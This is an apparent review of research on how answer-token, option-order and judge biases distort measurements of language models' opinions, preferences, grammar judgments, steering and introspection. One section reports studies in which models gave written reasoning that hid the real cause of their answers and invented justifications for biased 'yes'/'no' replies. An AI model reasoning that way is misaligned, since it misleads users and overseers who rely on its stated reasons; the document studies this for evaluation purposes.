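The first word fails after a negative question because "yes" and "no" can respond to two different things. All four of these replies to "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" are possible:

| Reply | What the first word responds to |
|---|---|
| "Yes, I agree." | The word "agree" |
| "No, I do not agree." | The word "agree" |
| "Yes, I do not agree." | The whole statement "you do not agree" |
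| "No, I agree." | The whole statement "you do not agree" |

People use both conventions. Linguists usually say that English speakers respond to the term and Japanese speakers to the whole statement, but usage varies with the wording and the situation. German has "doch" and French has "si" for contradicting a negative statement.

Models vary in the same way. On average across models, only 22% of replies to English questions of the form "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?" used the first word to respond to the term ("agree" or "oppose"), compared with 99% for "Don't you think it was wrong?" A rule that always takes "yes" to affirm the term would misread most replies to the first kind of question and almost none to the second.

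Knowing the language isn't enough to choose a rule. For questions like "Wasn't it wrong?", the first word responded to the term in 97% of English replies, 91% of French, 58% of German and 21% of Chinese. Models also differed within a language. For the Japanese version of "Do you not oppose?", Claude Sonnet 5 mostly responded to the term, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly responded to the whole statement.

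A model that begins every reply with "No" because of a token preference will seem to follow one convention when it disagrees and the other when it agrees. The rest of the sentence usually makes clear whether the model agrees.

### Three answer habits

Huang and colleagues also measured three preferences in the models' answers that are separate from their judgments. The first is between "yes" and "no" as the opening word. The other two come from the letter format, and are for the proposition listed second and for the proposition that contains the term named in the question.

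The yes/no figures are half the difference between the two wordings of a question, whereas Huang's study of dilemmas uses the full difference. The average of −0.11 for "yes" over "no" would be −0.22 on that study's scale.

The table gives averages over all models and languages, followed by the range of the model averages:

| Preference | Plain questions | Range across models | Negative questions |
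|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" over "no" | −0.11 | −0.19 to −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Second proposition over first | +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Named term over the other term | +0.08 | +0.02 to +0.20 | −0.02 |

Mistral Medium 3.5 had the strongest average of any model for both the second and third preferences. Reversing the order of the propositions balances the preference for the second proposition but doesn't remove the effect of the named term, so the evaluator also has to ask the question with the opposite term.

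When the questions were negative, the preference for the second proposition hardly changed, but the preference for the named term almost disappeared. The average preference for "yes" over "no" moved closer to zero, but this doesn't mean that the models had lost their preference for "no". The sign of this preference changed in 19 of the 48 combinations of model and language, because "yes" now often affirmed the opposite side.

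### What free text can lose

A model that answers freely can avoid taking a side. In the multilingual study, 85% of the free sentences took a clear side, compared with 99% of the letter answers. The scores leave out undecided replies, and this omission can distort the results. If, out of 100 replies, a model condemns an act in 40, defends it in 20 and takes no side in 40, its score is 67% condemnation, even though only 40% of its replies condemned the act. Reporting the undecided share alongside the score avoids this problem.

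Hedging was much rarer in Huang's dilemmas. One likely reason is that models were asked to choose between two actions in the dilemmas, but to give an opinion about someone's conduct in the stories. The free-text question therefore also differed slightly from the yes/no questions. A model can approve of an action that it wouldn't take, or take one that it considers only the lesser evil. The data showed that the methods agreed for Huang's dilemmas, but agreement on other subjects would have to be tested.

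Free text also shows less about how strongly a model leans. Story scores were at one of the two extremes in 81% of cases with free sentences and 49% with letters. Part of the gap arises because the letter scores average over two option orders, but with one order and one reply per question, letter scores were still at an extreme in only 57% of cases.

Repeating the question doesn't help much. Three clear free-text replies to the same plain question disagreed in only 2.5% of cases, so a model that slightly favours one side may give the same written answer nearly every time.

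The lost detail may matter when comparing models. Huang and colleagues removed each story's average judgment from the profiles, then found the most similar profile to each one. The closest match was the same model in another language in 39 of 48 cases with letters, but in only 15 with free sentences, though chance would give about five.

Guo and colleagues found a more extreme loss of detail in forecasts. Qwen3-14B's written forecast was 70 for 232 of 240 texts. On average across four models, written forecasts separated correct from incorrect answers less well than token probabilities taken after the prepared opening.

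But some of the extra detail in the letter scores comes from the wording of the question. Naming the opposite term in the question changed the judgment substantially in 27% of comparisons with letters and in only 8% with free sentences. Free text is therefore better for finding out which side a model takes than for measuring how close the decision was.

### Bias in the judge

A judge model can have the same kinds of preference as the model under test, especially when it compares two similar responses. Recording a decision already stated in the written answer is easier than making such a comparison, so the text should usually outweigh the judge's preferences.

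Huang's checks support this for the dilemmas. Swapping the order of the two courses in the judge's prompt didn't reverse the recorded decision in any of 2,257 pairs. Replacing the judge's answer labels with neutral ones and exchanging their meanings didn't reverse it in any of 1,123.

Huang also coded 120 difficult replies without seeing the judges' verdicts. Huang and the Claude judge both found a decision in 91 replies, and they agreed on its direction every time. Where Huang and the GPT judge both found a decision, they disagreed on its direction once. Agreement on whether a reply contained a decision at all was lower, at 87.9% with the Claude judge and 78.3% with the GPT judge.

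The multilingual study points to the same weakness. Native readers labelled 400 replies in English, Chinese, German and Japanese and agreed with the judge on 95.5%. In all 18 disagreements, the judge had recorded the reply as mixed or conditional, while the reader thought it took a side. These replies typically stated a view and then added a reservation. Such a judge will rarely record the opposite of a model's stated view, but it may overstate how often the model hedges.

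None of the Korean or French replies had human labels. Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence for them, because models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

The judge's answer also has to be read, and some evaluation software does this with first-token scoring. Guo and colleagues found that AlpacaEval, a tool for comparing model responses, reads token probabilities in 12 of its 44 judge configurations. In OpenCompass, another evaluation toolkit, 27 of 131 judge configurations quote a lettered question and take the first "A" or "B" in the judge's reply as the verdict.

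If the judge starts by answering the quoted question, the software can record the letter of that answer as the verdict. Guo and colleagues counted the configurations with this design but didn't measure how often each one fails. Still, an evaluator who switches to written answers to avoid reading the wrong token could run into the same problem when the software extracts the verdict from the text.

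### Reasoning that justifies a biased answer

The reasons a model often gives in a written answer may not be what determined the answer, though they can make it look more trustworthy than a single word. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this with prompts whose solved examples always had "A" as the correct answer. The pattern influenced the models' answers to new questions, but the models didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

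Later work found a similar problem without a planted pattern. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The models reasoned step by step before giving a final "YES" or "NO", and another model recorded which answer the reasoning supported.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, and it correctly answered "No" in 99% of replies. The reason given in one reply was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered "No" in 63% of replies. The reason given in one of these was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

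Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 such pairs and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as biased only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched a general lean towards "Yes" or "No" on questions of that type. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini and 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was much lower in reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. These models are now old, so the rates don't describe current ones.

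Longer reasoning didn't always help. With a much larger reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher rate, because it invented reasons for answers to some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

The cause of the bias is not fully established. Some models gave different release dates for the same film depending on which answer the date had to support, and the researchers could partly predict the bias from the models' internal vectors before the reasoning began. Both findings suggest that a model sometimes leans towards an answer first and then produces reasons to support it. Reversing a question might also lead a model to recall different facts, which could change its answer without any bias towards "Yes" or "No". The direction of the bias depended on the type of question, so it wasn't simply a fixed preference for one token.

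This experiment shows that a judge can read the reasoning correctly and still record a biased answer. Each argument may look sound on its own, and the contradiction appears only when the evaluator compares it with the answer to the opposite question, so evaluators need to ask opposite questions even when they read written answers. The models still had to finish with "YES" or "NO", so the experiment doesn't show that the same bias affects replies with no answer code.

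## What remains of opinions, preferences and grammar judgments

Removing a token preference from a model's answers may not leave a stable judgment. A stable judgment did remain on Huang's moral dilemmas, since ratings, balanced yes/no answers and written decisions ranked the cases similarly. The results are different for survey answers, choices between outcomes and grammar judgments, and researchers disagree about what they mean in each case.

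### Survey answers

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, on subjects such as income, education and health insurance. They compared the models' answers with those of the US population, using responses from about 3.2 million people.

The models' answers depended little on the question. People divide almost evenly when the survey asks their sex, but most answer "No" when it asks whether they have given birth in the past year. A given base model divided its answers about as evenly on one question as on the other. Larger models divided their answers more evenly than smaller ones, whatever the question.

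To find out why, the researchers measured each model's A-bias, its tendency to choose the answer labelled "A". They asked every question with its options in many different orders, averaged the probability of "A", and subtracted the share that an unbiased model would give it:

A-bias = average P("A") − 1/k

Here k is the number of options. A model that gives "A" an average probability of 55% on four-option questions has an A-bias of 0.30. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. "A" was always listed first in this test, so the figure includes any preference for the first position. But the models still favoured "A" when the researchers moved it to other positions.

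The researchers also averaged the probability of each answer over all the orders. After this averaging, base models of every size gave almost uniform answers to every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions, but they weren't consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

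These results undercut earlier claims about whose opinions models hold. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) had reported that base models were most similar to moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and that models poorly reflected the opinions of widowed people and people over 65.

A model with no opinions could produce this pattern. Suppose it divides its answers to a yes/no question evenly, and an evaluator compares them with the answers of three groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made such comparisons using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible answers, where p is the model's share for each answer and q is the group's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

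| Group | Share answering "yes" | Divergence of an evenly divided model |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0.02 |
| Y | 90% | 0.51 |
| Z | 10% | 0.51 |

The model seems to represent group X best, but only because that group is the most divided. Groups Y and Z hold opposite views but get the same score.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used. In Santurkar and colleagues' data, models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to uniform. The answers of widowed people and people over 65 were the furthest from uniform in their categories. The similarity scores therefore mostly reflected how divided each group was and contained little information about the models.

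Santurkar and colleagues also reported that training on human feedback moved models' answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this could be another effect of the order and labels of the answer options. On the opinion surveys, three tuned models with the most pre-training compute didn't follow the general pattern before the adjustment, so this explanation may fit stronger models less well.

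More recent studies still find that order affects survey answers, though mostly in small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples from a version of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The average answers under the two orders differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly a full step on a five-point scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects in all the models it tested on four-option opinion questions. When the models could answer freely, reasoning made them take sides more often. With reasoning, one Gemma model's refusals and neutral answers fell from 123 to 69 out of 3,160.

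Balancing the order doesn't make a model's answers resemble people's. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models with people in a shopping survey. Top models did well at predicting which brand people would choose, but in predicting how many items people would buy, no model beat a baseline that ignored the conditions described in the question.

Fine-tuning on survey data can bring a model's answers closer to those of human groups, as *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes, so uniform answers aren't inevitable. None of these newer studies repeats the census comparison with a current leading model, so the evidence for nearly uniform answers is strong for older base models but much weaker for the models people use now.

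### Choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, concluded that models have coherent preferences. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required them to reply with "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 1, used both orders of the options, and combined the counts.

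They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The cumulative normal distribution Φ converts any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. If one set of utilities predicts the choices well, the choices fit a single ranking. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

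Critics objected that the order of the options sometimes influenced the answer more than their content did. In Mazeika and colleagues' own data, on five randomly chosen pairs where the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

Mazeika and colleagues replied that models forced to choose between options express indifference by giving the same letter regardless of the order. When the options were $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. If so, averaging over both orders correctly records the $3,000 case as a tie. Utility models also predicted held-out choices better when the researchers averaged over both orders.

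The example shows that GPT-4o's answers depend on the amount of money, but not that "A" expresses indifference. A constant bias towards "A" would produce the same answers if the preference was too weak to overcome it at $3,000 but strong enough at the other two amounts. The better predictions don't show that "A" expresses indifference either, because the utility model has no term for option order and will predict worse whenever order affects the answers, whatever the cause.

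Averaging can also make a real preference look like indifference. The table applies the additive model from earlier to a pull of 4 towards "A", in log-odds:

| Stance in favour of x | Chooses x when x is A | Chooses x when x is B | Average | Without the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 4.7% | 52% | 73% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 26.9% | 63% | 95% |

As in the earlier example, averaging the percentages shows which of two outcomes a model prefers, provided that the token bias is the same in both orders, but it understates how strong the preference is. Averaging the log-odds of choosing x across the two orders would recover that strength exactly, but ten replies per order are too few to distinguish 98.2% from 99.3%.

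Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more decisive. They measured decisiveness from the averaged answers, so it would increase if larger models had the same preferences but weaker token bias. The same effect may explain some of the uniform answers in the census study, which also averaged probabilities. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because the larger base models had a weaker A-bias but their averaged answers were just as uniform.

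There is better evidence that the rankings themselves are real. GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes similarly when the labels were "1" and "2", "Red" and "Blue", or "Alpha" and "Beta", so its ranking didn't depend on a preference for a particular letter.

### How often position decides the choice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested how option order affects investment choices, where they could control how much the options differed. They asked seven open models to choose between two portfolios with stated returns and risks, and presented each pair in both orders. If a model picked the same letter both times, its choice depended on position or label rather than on the portfolios.

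| Type of choice | Same letter in both orders | Average strength of preference, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| One portfolio has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Both portfolios have equal estimated utility for the model | 42% | 1.8 |

The zero in the first row comes from 1,260 comparisons. As in Huang's dilemmas, the bias mattered most when the model was close to indifferent between the options.

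The pull also varied between pairs of portfolios. In Llama 3.1 70B it was nearly constant, averaging about 0.56 in log-odds and differing by 0.07 between easier and harder choices. In Gemma 4 31B it averaged −0.72 and differed by 0.85. In Qwen 3 8B it was toward the first option in one set of pairs (+0.30) and toward the second in randomly drawn sets (−0.99). Asking each pair in both orders can still cancel a pull that varies this way, but a single average correction such as PriDe's can't.

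Buchanan and Foster also printed the same portfolio under both letters and scored the answers on an index that equals 1 when both letters are equally likely. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.0000 with three different prompts. A constant pull of −0.72 would have divided its answers roughly one to two, which suggests that the pull is much stronger when the options are identical. This gives some support to Mazeika and colleagues' idea that models default to one letter when they are indifferent. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84 with the main prompt, so the pattern isn't general.

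The pull toward one option persisted after reasoning in the four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested. It rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.30 in favour of the first option to 1.14 in favour of the second in Qwen 3 8B. The portfolios' content also gained influence, but by less, so the pull became 1.6 to 3.2 times as strong relative to content. In larger models, however, Huang found that preferences for letters mostly disappeared when the models reasoned at length.

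### Inconsistency that order doesn't explain

Some contradictions remain after balancing the order of the options. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people in moral dilemmas. The researchers presented the options in both orders, with four wordings and random labels. In one dilemma, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

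Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain such answers. If a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. This rule, called strong stochastic transitivity, holds if every item has a fixed score and the noise is the same for all items. All seven models violated it more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed.

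This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' utility model, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.3 and 0.3. The utility model then predicts a choice of y over z 88% of the time but x over z only 63%, which breaks the rule even though the averages are consistent. But no choice of variances can produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

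Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers combine several internally consistent rankings. They estimated that Gemma 4 31B used about one ranking for moral dilemmas and three for jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B used nearly five for moral dilemmas. If this is right, averaging a model's replies can hide real disagreement between them, which matters because each user receives only one reply.

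The rankings need not represent different values, though. OLMo 3 7B also needed nearly five rankings for city populations, where only one ranking is correct. Inconsistent recall of facts could produce the same result. Chawla and colleagues also don't claim that the rankings exist as separate mechanisms inside the model.

### Whether stated preferences predict behavior

A preference that exists only in lettered questions should not predict what a model does in other tasks. At the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this with five leading models, which they don't name. They first ranked 72 possible recipients of donations by asking each model to compare them in pairs, with the order balanced. Then they compared the rankings with the models' behavior in separate sessions:

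| Task | Rank correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Rank 36 recipients in one reply | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advise a user which of two recipients to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divide $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Avoid refusing to give advice about a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answer reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | −0.24 to 0.64 |

The division of $100,000 is especially useful because the models replied with amounts for named recipients, so a preference for "A" or "B" can't explain why those amounts matched the earlier choices. The advice task is weaker evidence of an effect on behavior, since asking which of two recipients to support is almost the same as asking which one the model prefers.

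On the reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred recipient would benefit, one showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction, and two showed no clear relationship. Preferences had no detectable effect on more complex tasks the models carried out as agents. The preferences are stable across several ways of asking, but there is little evidence that they affect how well a model performs.

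### Judgments about grammar

Researchers can check a model's answers about grammar against an answer key, which they can't do for opinions. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct, asking about each one ten times. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical. They covered eight phenomena, including adverb order and centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another.

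| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Yes–no lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | +0.20 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | +0.78 |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 57.0% | 75.0% | +0.50 |

These figures imply that text-davinci-003 accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences but rejected only about one in six of the ungrammatical ones. The models also often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question. The 80 people who judged the same sentences were more consistent and much better at recognising the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that nothing yet justified treating such models as theories of human language.

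The lean towards "yes" explains only a small part of the low accuracy. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates bias from sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart. Its measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(share of "yes" for grammatical sentences) − z(share of "yes" for ungrammatical sentences)

The function z is the inverse of Φ. A d′ of zero means the respondent can't tell the sentences apart. Dentella and colleagues found an average d′ of 0.63. An unbiased respondent with that sensitivity would be right about 62% of the time, which is Φ(0.63/2). Removing the bias would therefore have raised average accuracy by only about five points, from 57% to 62%.

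In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that the question tested the wrong ability. People can follow a grammatical rule without being able to explain it, and a model has to know what "grammatically correct" means before it can answer. Hu and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave to whole sentences.

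Each test sentence had a counterpart that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, forming a minimal pair. A model that has learned the rule should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. This method needs no answer token, so a preference for "yes" can't affect it. Both models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where people scored only 47.1%. The more probable a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more often people accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7.

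Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. For instance, Dentella and colleagues had classified sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted them.

Finally, they gave four models the same instructions as the human participants, who had answered "C" for correct and "N" for not correct. The lean towards "yes" disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. The two older models still performed near chance, as their low sensitivity would suggest, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed people. The test doesn't show whether the word "yes" had caused the bias, because the new instructions changed the answer symbols and restricted the form of the reply, and "C" always meant "correct".

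In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this comparison held people and models to different standards. They developed the argument in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (2024). People had judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to give one sentence in a pair a higher probability than the other. If probabilities reflect knowledge of grammar, a cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

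The best cut-off they found in Hu and colleagues' data classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as the models' own yes/no answers. For 13 other models and two sets of sentences, the best cut-offs classified 55% to 61% correctly. Leivada and colleagues add that GPT-4's good result could have come from seeing the test sentences, which were already online. They also object that Hu and colleagues accepted a reply about meeting John and Karen as correct because it ended in "C".

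Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why a cut-off should fail even for a model that knows the rules. The probability of a sentence s depends on what someone wants to say as well as on grammar:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over all possible messages m and both values of g, which is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if the speaker makes an error. GPT-2 gives the grammatical sentence "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" because people seldom write about several moons. The two sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same message, so its probability largely cancels when they are compared, and the difference in grammar remains.

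The researchers tested this account on about 280,000 minimal pairs in English and Chinese. In the English data, models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers ignored the pairing, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. The gap between the two figures is fairly small, partly because the best scores for unpaired sentences corrected for sentence length.

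The lack of a clear cut-off is therefore not evidence that models haven't learned grammar. But Dentella and colleagues were right that the older models were unreliable when asked about a single sentence. Sentence probabilities show whether a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical text, which is a different ability from reporting that distinction in yes/no answers, so a study that measures only one can't settle claims about the other.

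### What the pull means

All three disputes depend on how researchers interpret the pull towards an answer token. One interpretation is that the pull is an error added to a judgment, so an evaluator should remove it and report what is left, as Mazeika and colleagues do by averaging. This makes sense when different methods recover the same judgment, as in the donation study, where lettered choices, complete rankings and amounts of money largely agreed.

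Others think an evaluation should report the bias as part of the model's behavior. A user gets a reply to one order of the options, not an average over all orders. Buchanan and Foster study models that make financial choices for people, where an option's position can determine what someone buys. Subtracting the position effect would give a more accurate estimate of the model's preference but a less accurate prediction of its choice.

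Averages can hide how often this happens. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested how often a model chose "unknown" on questions about social bias. Using one fixed order instead of averaging over three changed the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but the order determined whether the model answered or chose "unknown" on 7.8% of the questions. The effect therefore matters mainly to people who rely on the answer to a particular question.

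The pull might also mean that the model has no settled judgment. The census results fit this interpretation best, because little besides the order and labels of the options seemed to determine the base models' answers. But many of the census questions ask about a respondent's own income, family or health insurance. A language model has none of these, so its lack of judgment there is unsurprising and doesn't show that it lacks opinions on other subjects.

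It is harder to tell a missing judgment from indifference. Suppose GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, and does the same when the amount is $3,500. If it prefers $3,500 to $3,000, it can't be indifferent in both comparisons. Either a pull towards "A" is hiding a weak preference, or the model has no definite exchange rate between cars and money. The log-odds of choosing the money, averaged over both orders, could help to separate these explanations. They should rise steadily with the amount if there is a hidden preference, but might stay flat or change irregularly if there is no definite exchange rate. The amounts in Mazeika and colleagues' example ($1,000, $3,000 and $10,000) are too far apart for this test.

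A bias towards certain answers doesn't by itself show that a model has no judgment. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a model that chooses between options without generating text. Fine-tuning it on shuffled options eliminated most order-dependent answers to realistic questions. The model still favoured some positions when all the options had identical descriptions, so a bias can persist in a model that answers ordinary questions consistently.

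## Asking "yes" or "no" after altering a model's activations

Researchers can alter a model's activations while it processes a prompt, then ask a yes/no question or a multiple-choice question with lettered answers to find out what changed. This adds a source of error, because the alteration itself can make "Yes" or "A" more likely without changing the model's judgment.

### Activations and steering vectors

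Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes a text, including the vector that each layer updates for every token. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to these activations to change the model's output in a chosen way.

Researchers usually build a steering vector by running the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a flattering reply and a frank one, and averaging the differences between the activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common version, Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses the activations at the last token of each text. It then scales the average difference by a multiplier, which sets the strength, and adds the result at every token while the model writes.

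The two texts often contain the same question and lettered options and differ only in the final answer letter. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, points out that this contrast is well controlled but creates a format mismatch, because the vector comes from answer letters but must work on ordinary prose.

The last step of the network shows how a vector can favour an answer token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are

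log-odds = h · (w_yes − w_no)

Here h is the final vector, w_yes and w_no are the rows of the output matrix for the two tokens, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If researchers add a vector v with strength α to h, the log-odds change by αv · (w_yes − w_no), whatever the question is. In practice researchers add the vector in an earlier layer, and the later layers transform it, so the effect can differ between questions, but part of it may still favour "Yes" on every question.

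### Vectors built from lettered and yes/no questions

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found such a problem in two older chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The researchers built steering vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a model's persona or its attitude to its own situation. Each question had options (A) and (B), which in some datasets stood for "Yes" and "No". They randomized which letter and which word expressed the target behavior, so that the vector wouldn't just encode "A" minus "B".

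They then measured how the log-odds of the target answer changed as they increased the vector's strength. A question's steerability is the slope of the line relating the two. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the behavior it was supposed to produce.

The answer token explained much of this variation in some datasets, despite the randomisation. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the target answer by 2 when that answer is "A" and lowers them by 1 when it is "B". The effect on the behavior is half the sum, 0.5, and the push towards "A" is half the difference, 1.5. An evaluator who only averages the two cases sees the small effect on the behavior and misses the larger push towards "A".

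The favoured letter differed between datasets, but "Yes" was usually easier to steer towards than "No". Tan and colleagues call this a steerability bias and distinguish it from ordinary token preference. Calibration doesn't remove this bias, because calibration subtracts a fixed preference from the answers, and the bias is in how much steering changes them.

Later work suggests that balancing the tokens isn't enough to make a vector represent the intended concept. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of prompt for building vectors. All seven worked on average, but the vectors often pointed in different directions from one another, and each often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual questions.

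In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged over the order of the options and still found an effect unrelated to the concept. They built a vector from correct minus wrong answers and added it to a small Gemma 3 model. The vector favoured whichever answer the model had already given the higher probability, right or wrong, so it amplified the model's existing preference instead of making the model more accurate.

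### Asking about an injected thought

The same technique is the basis of a much-discussed test of introspection, in the sense of a model's ability to report on its own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models at Anthropic, the company that develops them. The experiment had four steps:

1. Record the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector for the concept of bread.
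2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the vector from just before this question to the end of the reply.
4. Have another model judge the reply.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. Both models are now outdated, so the rate doesn't describe current ones.

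Most failures were denials. In one, the model denied detecting a thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept was "ocean", so the vector clearly influenced the text even though the model didn't report it correctly. At high strengths, the model wrote only about the concept or produced garbled text.

### How a disturbance can produce "yes"

The main objection is that injection may push the model towards "yes" on any question. Without an injection, the model strongly favours "no". Adding a vector could disturb the network and move the log-odds towards zero. The model would then sometimes answer "yes", even though nothing in it represents the fact that someone injected a thought.

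The log-odds can move towards zero in at least two ways. The disturbance might add a constant amount in favour of "yes", or it might make the model less sure of every answer, so that all log-odds shrink in proportion. This invented example compares adding 3.2 to the log-odds with dividing them by five:

| Question | "Yes" before | After adding 3.2 | After dividing by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? (log-odds −4) | 1.8% | 31% | 31% |
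| An obvious falsehood (−10) | 0.005% | 0.1% | 12% |
| A matter of taste (0) | 50% | 96% | 50% |
| An obvious truth (+10) | 99.995% | Nearly 100% | 88% |

Both disturbances raise "yes" on the detection question from 1.8% to 31%. This looks like a real ability, but it could also come from a preference for "yes" that appears only during an injection. The absence of false positives doesn't count against this explanation, because it shows only that the model has no standing preference for "yes".

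The second row shows why the usual control can fail. The constant push shifts the log-odds of "yes" by the same amount on both questions, but the model still says "yes" in only 0.1% of replies when asked whether humans can breathe underwater. An evaluator who sees that percentage may conclude that the injection affected only the detection question. Comparing log-odds reveals the shift on both questions, as does using a control question on which the model is evenly divided. Shrinkage, by contrast, has no effect on the evenly divided question but a visible one on the obvious falsehood.

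Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. That rules out strong shrinkage and a very large push towards "yes". A moderate push could still have left the answers unchanged if "no" was further ahead of "yes" on those questions than on the detection question.

Random vectors are a second control because they disturb the network without representing a concept. They had no effect until their size matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, which is four times the strength used in the main experiment. Even then, the model claimed detection in only 9 of 100 trials. The size of the disturbance therefore can't be the whole explanation. But concept vectors may disturb the network more than random vectors of the same size, since they lie along directions that the network uses.

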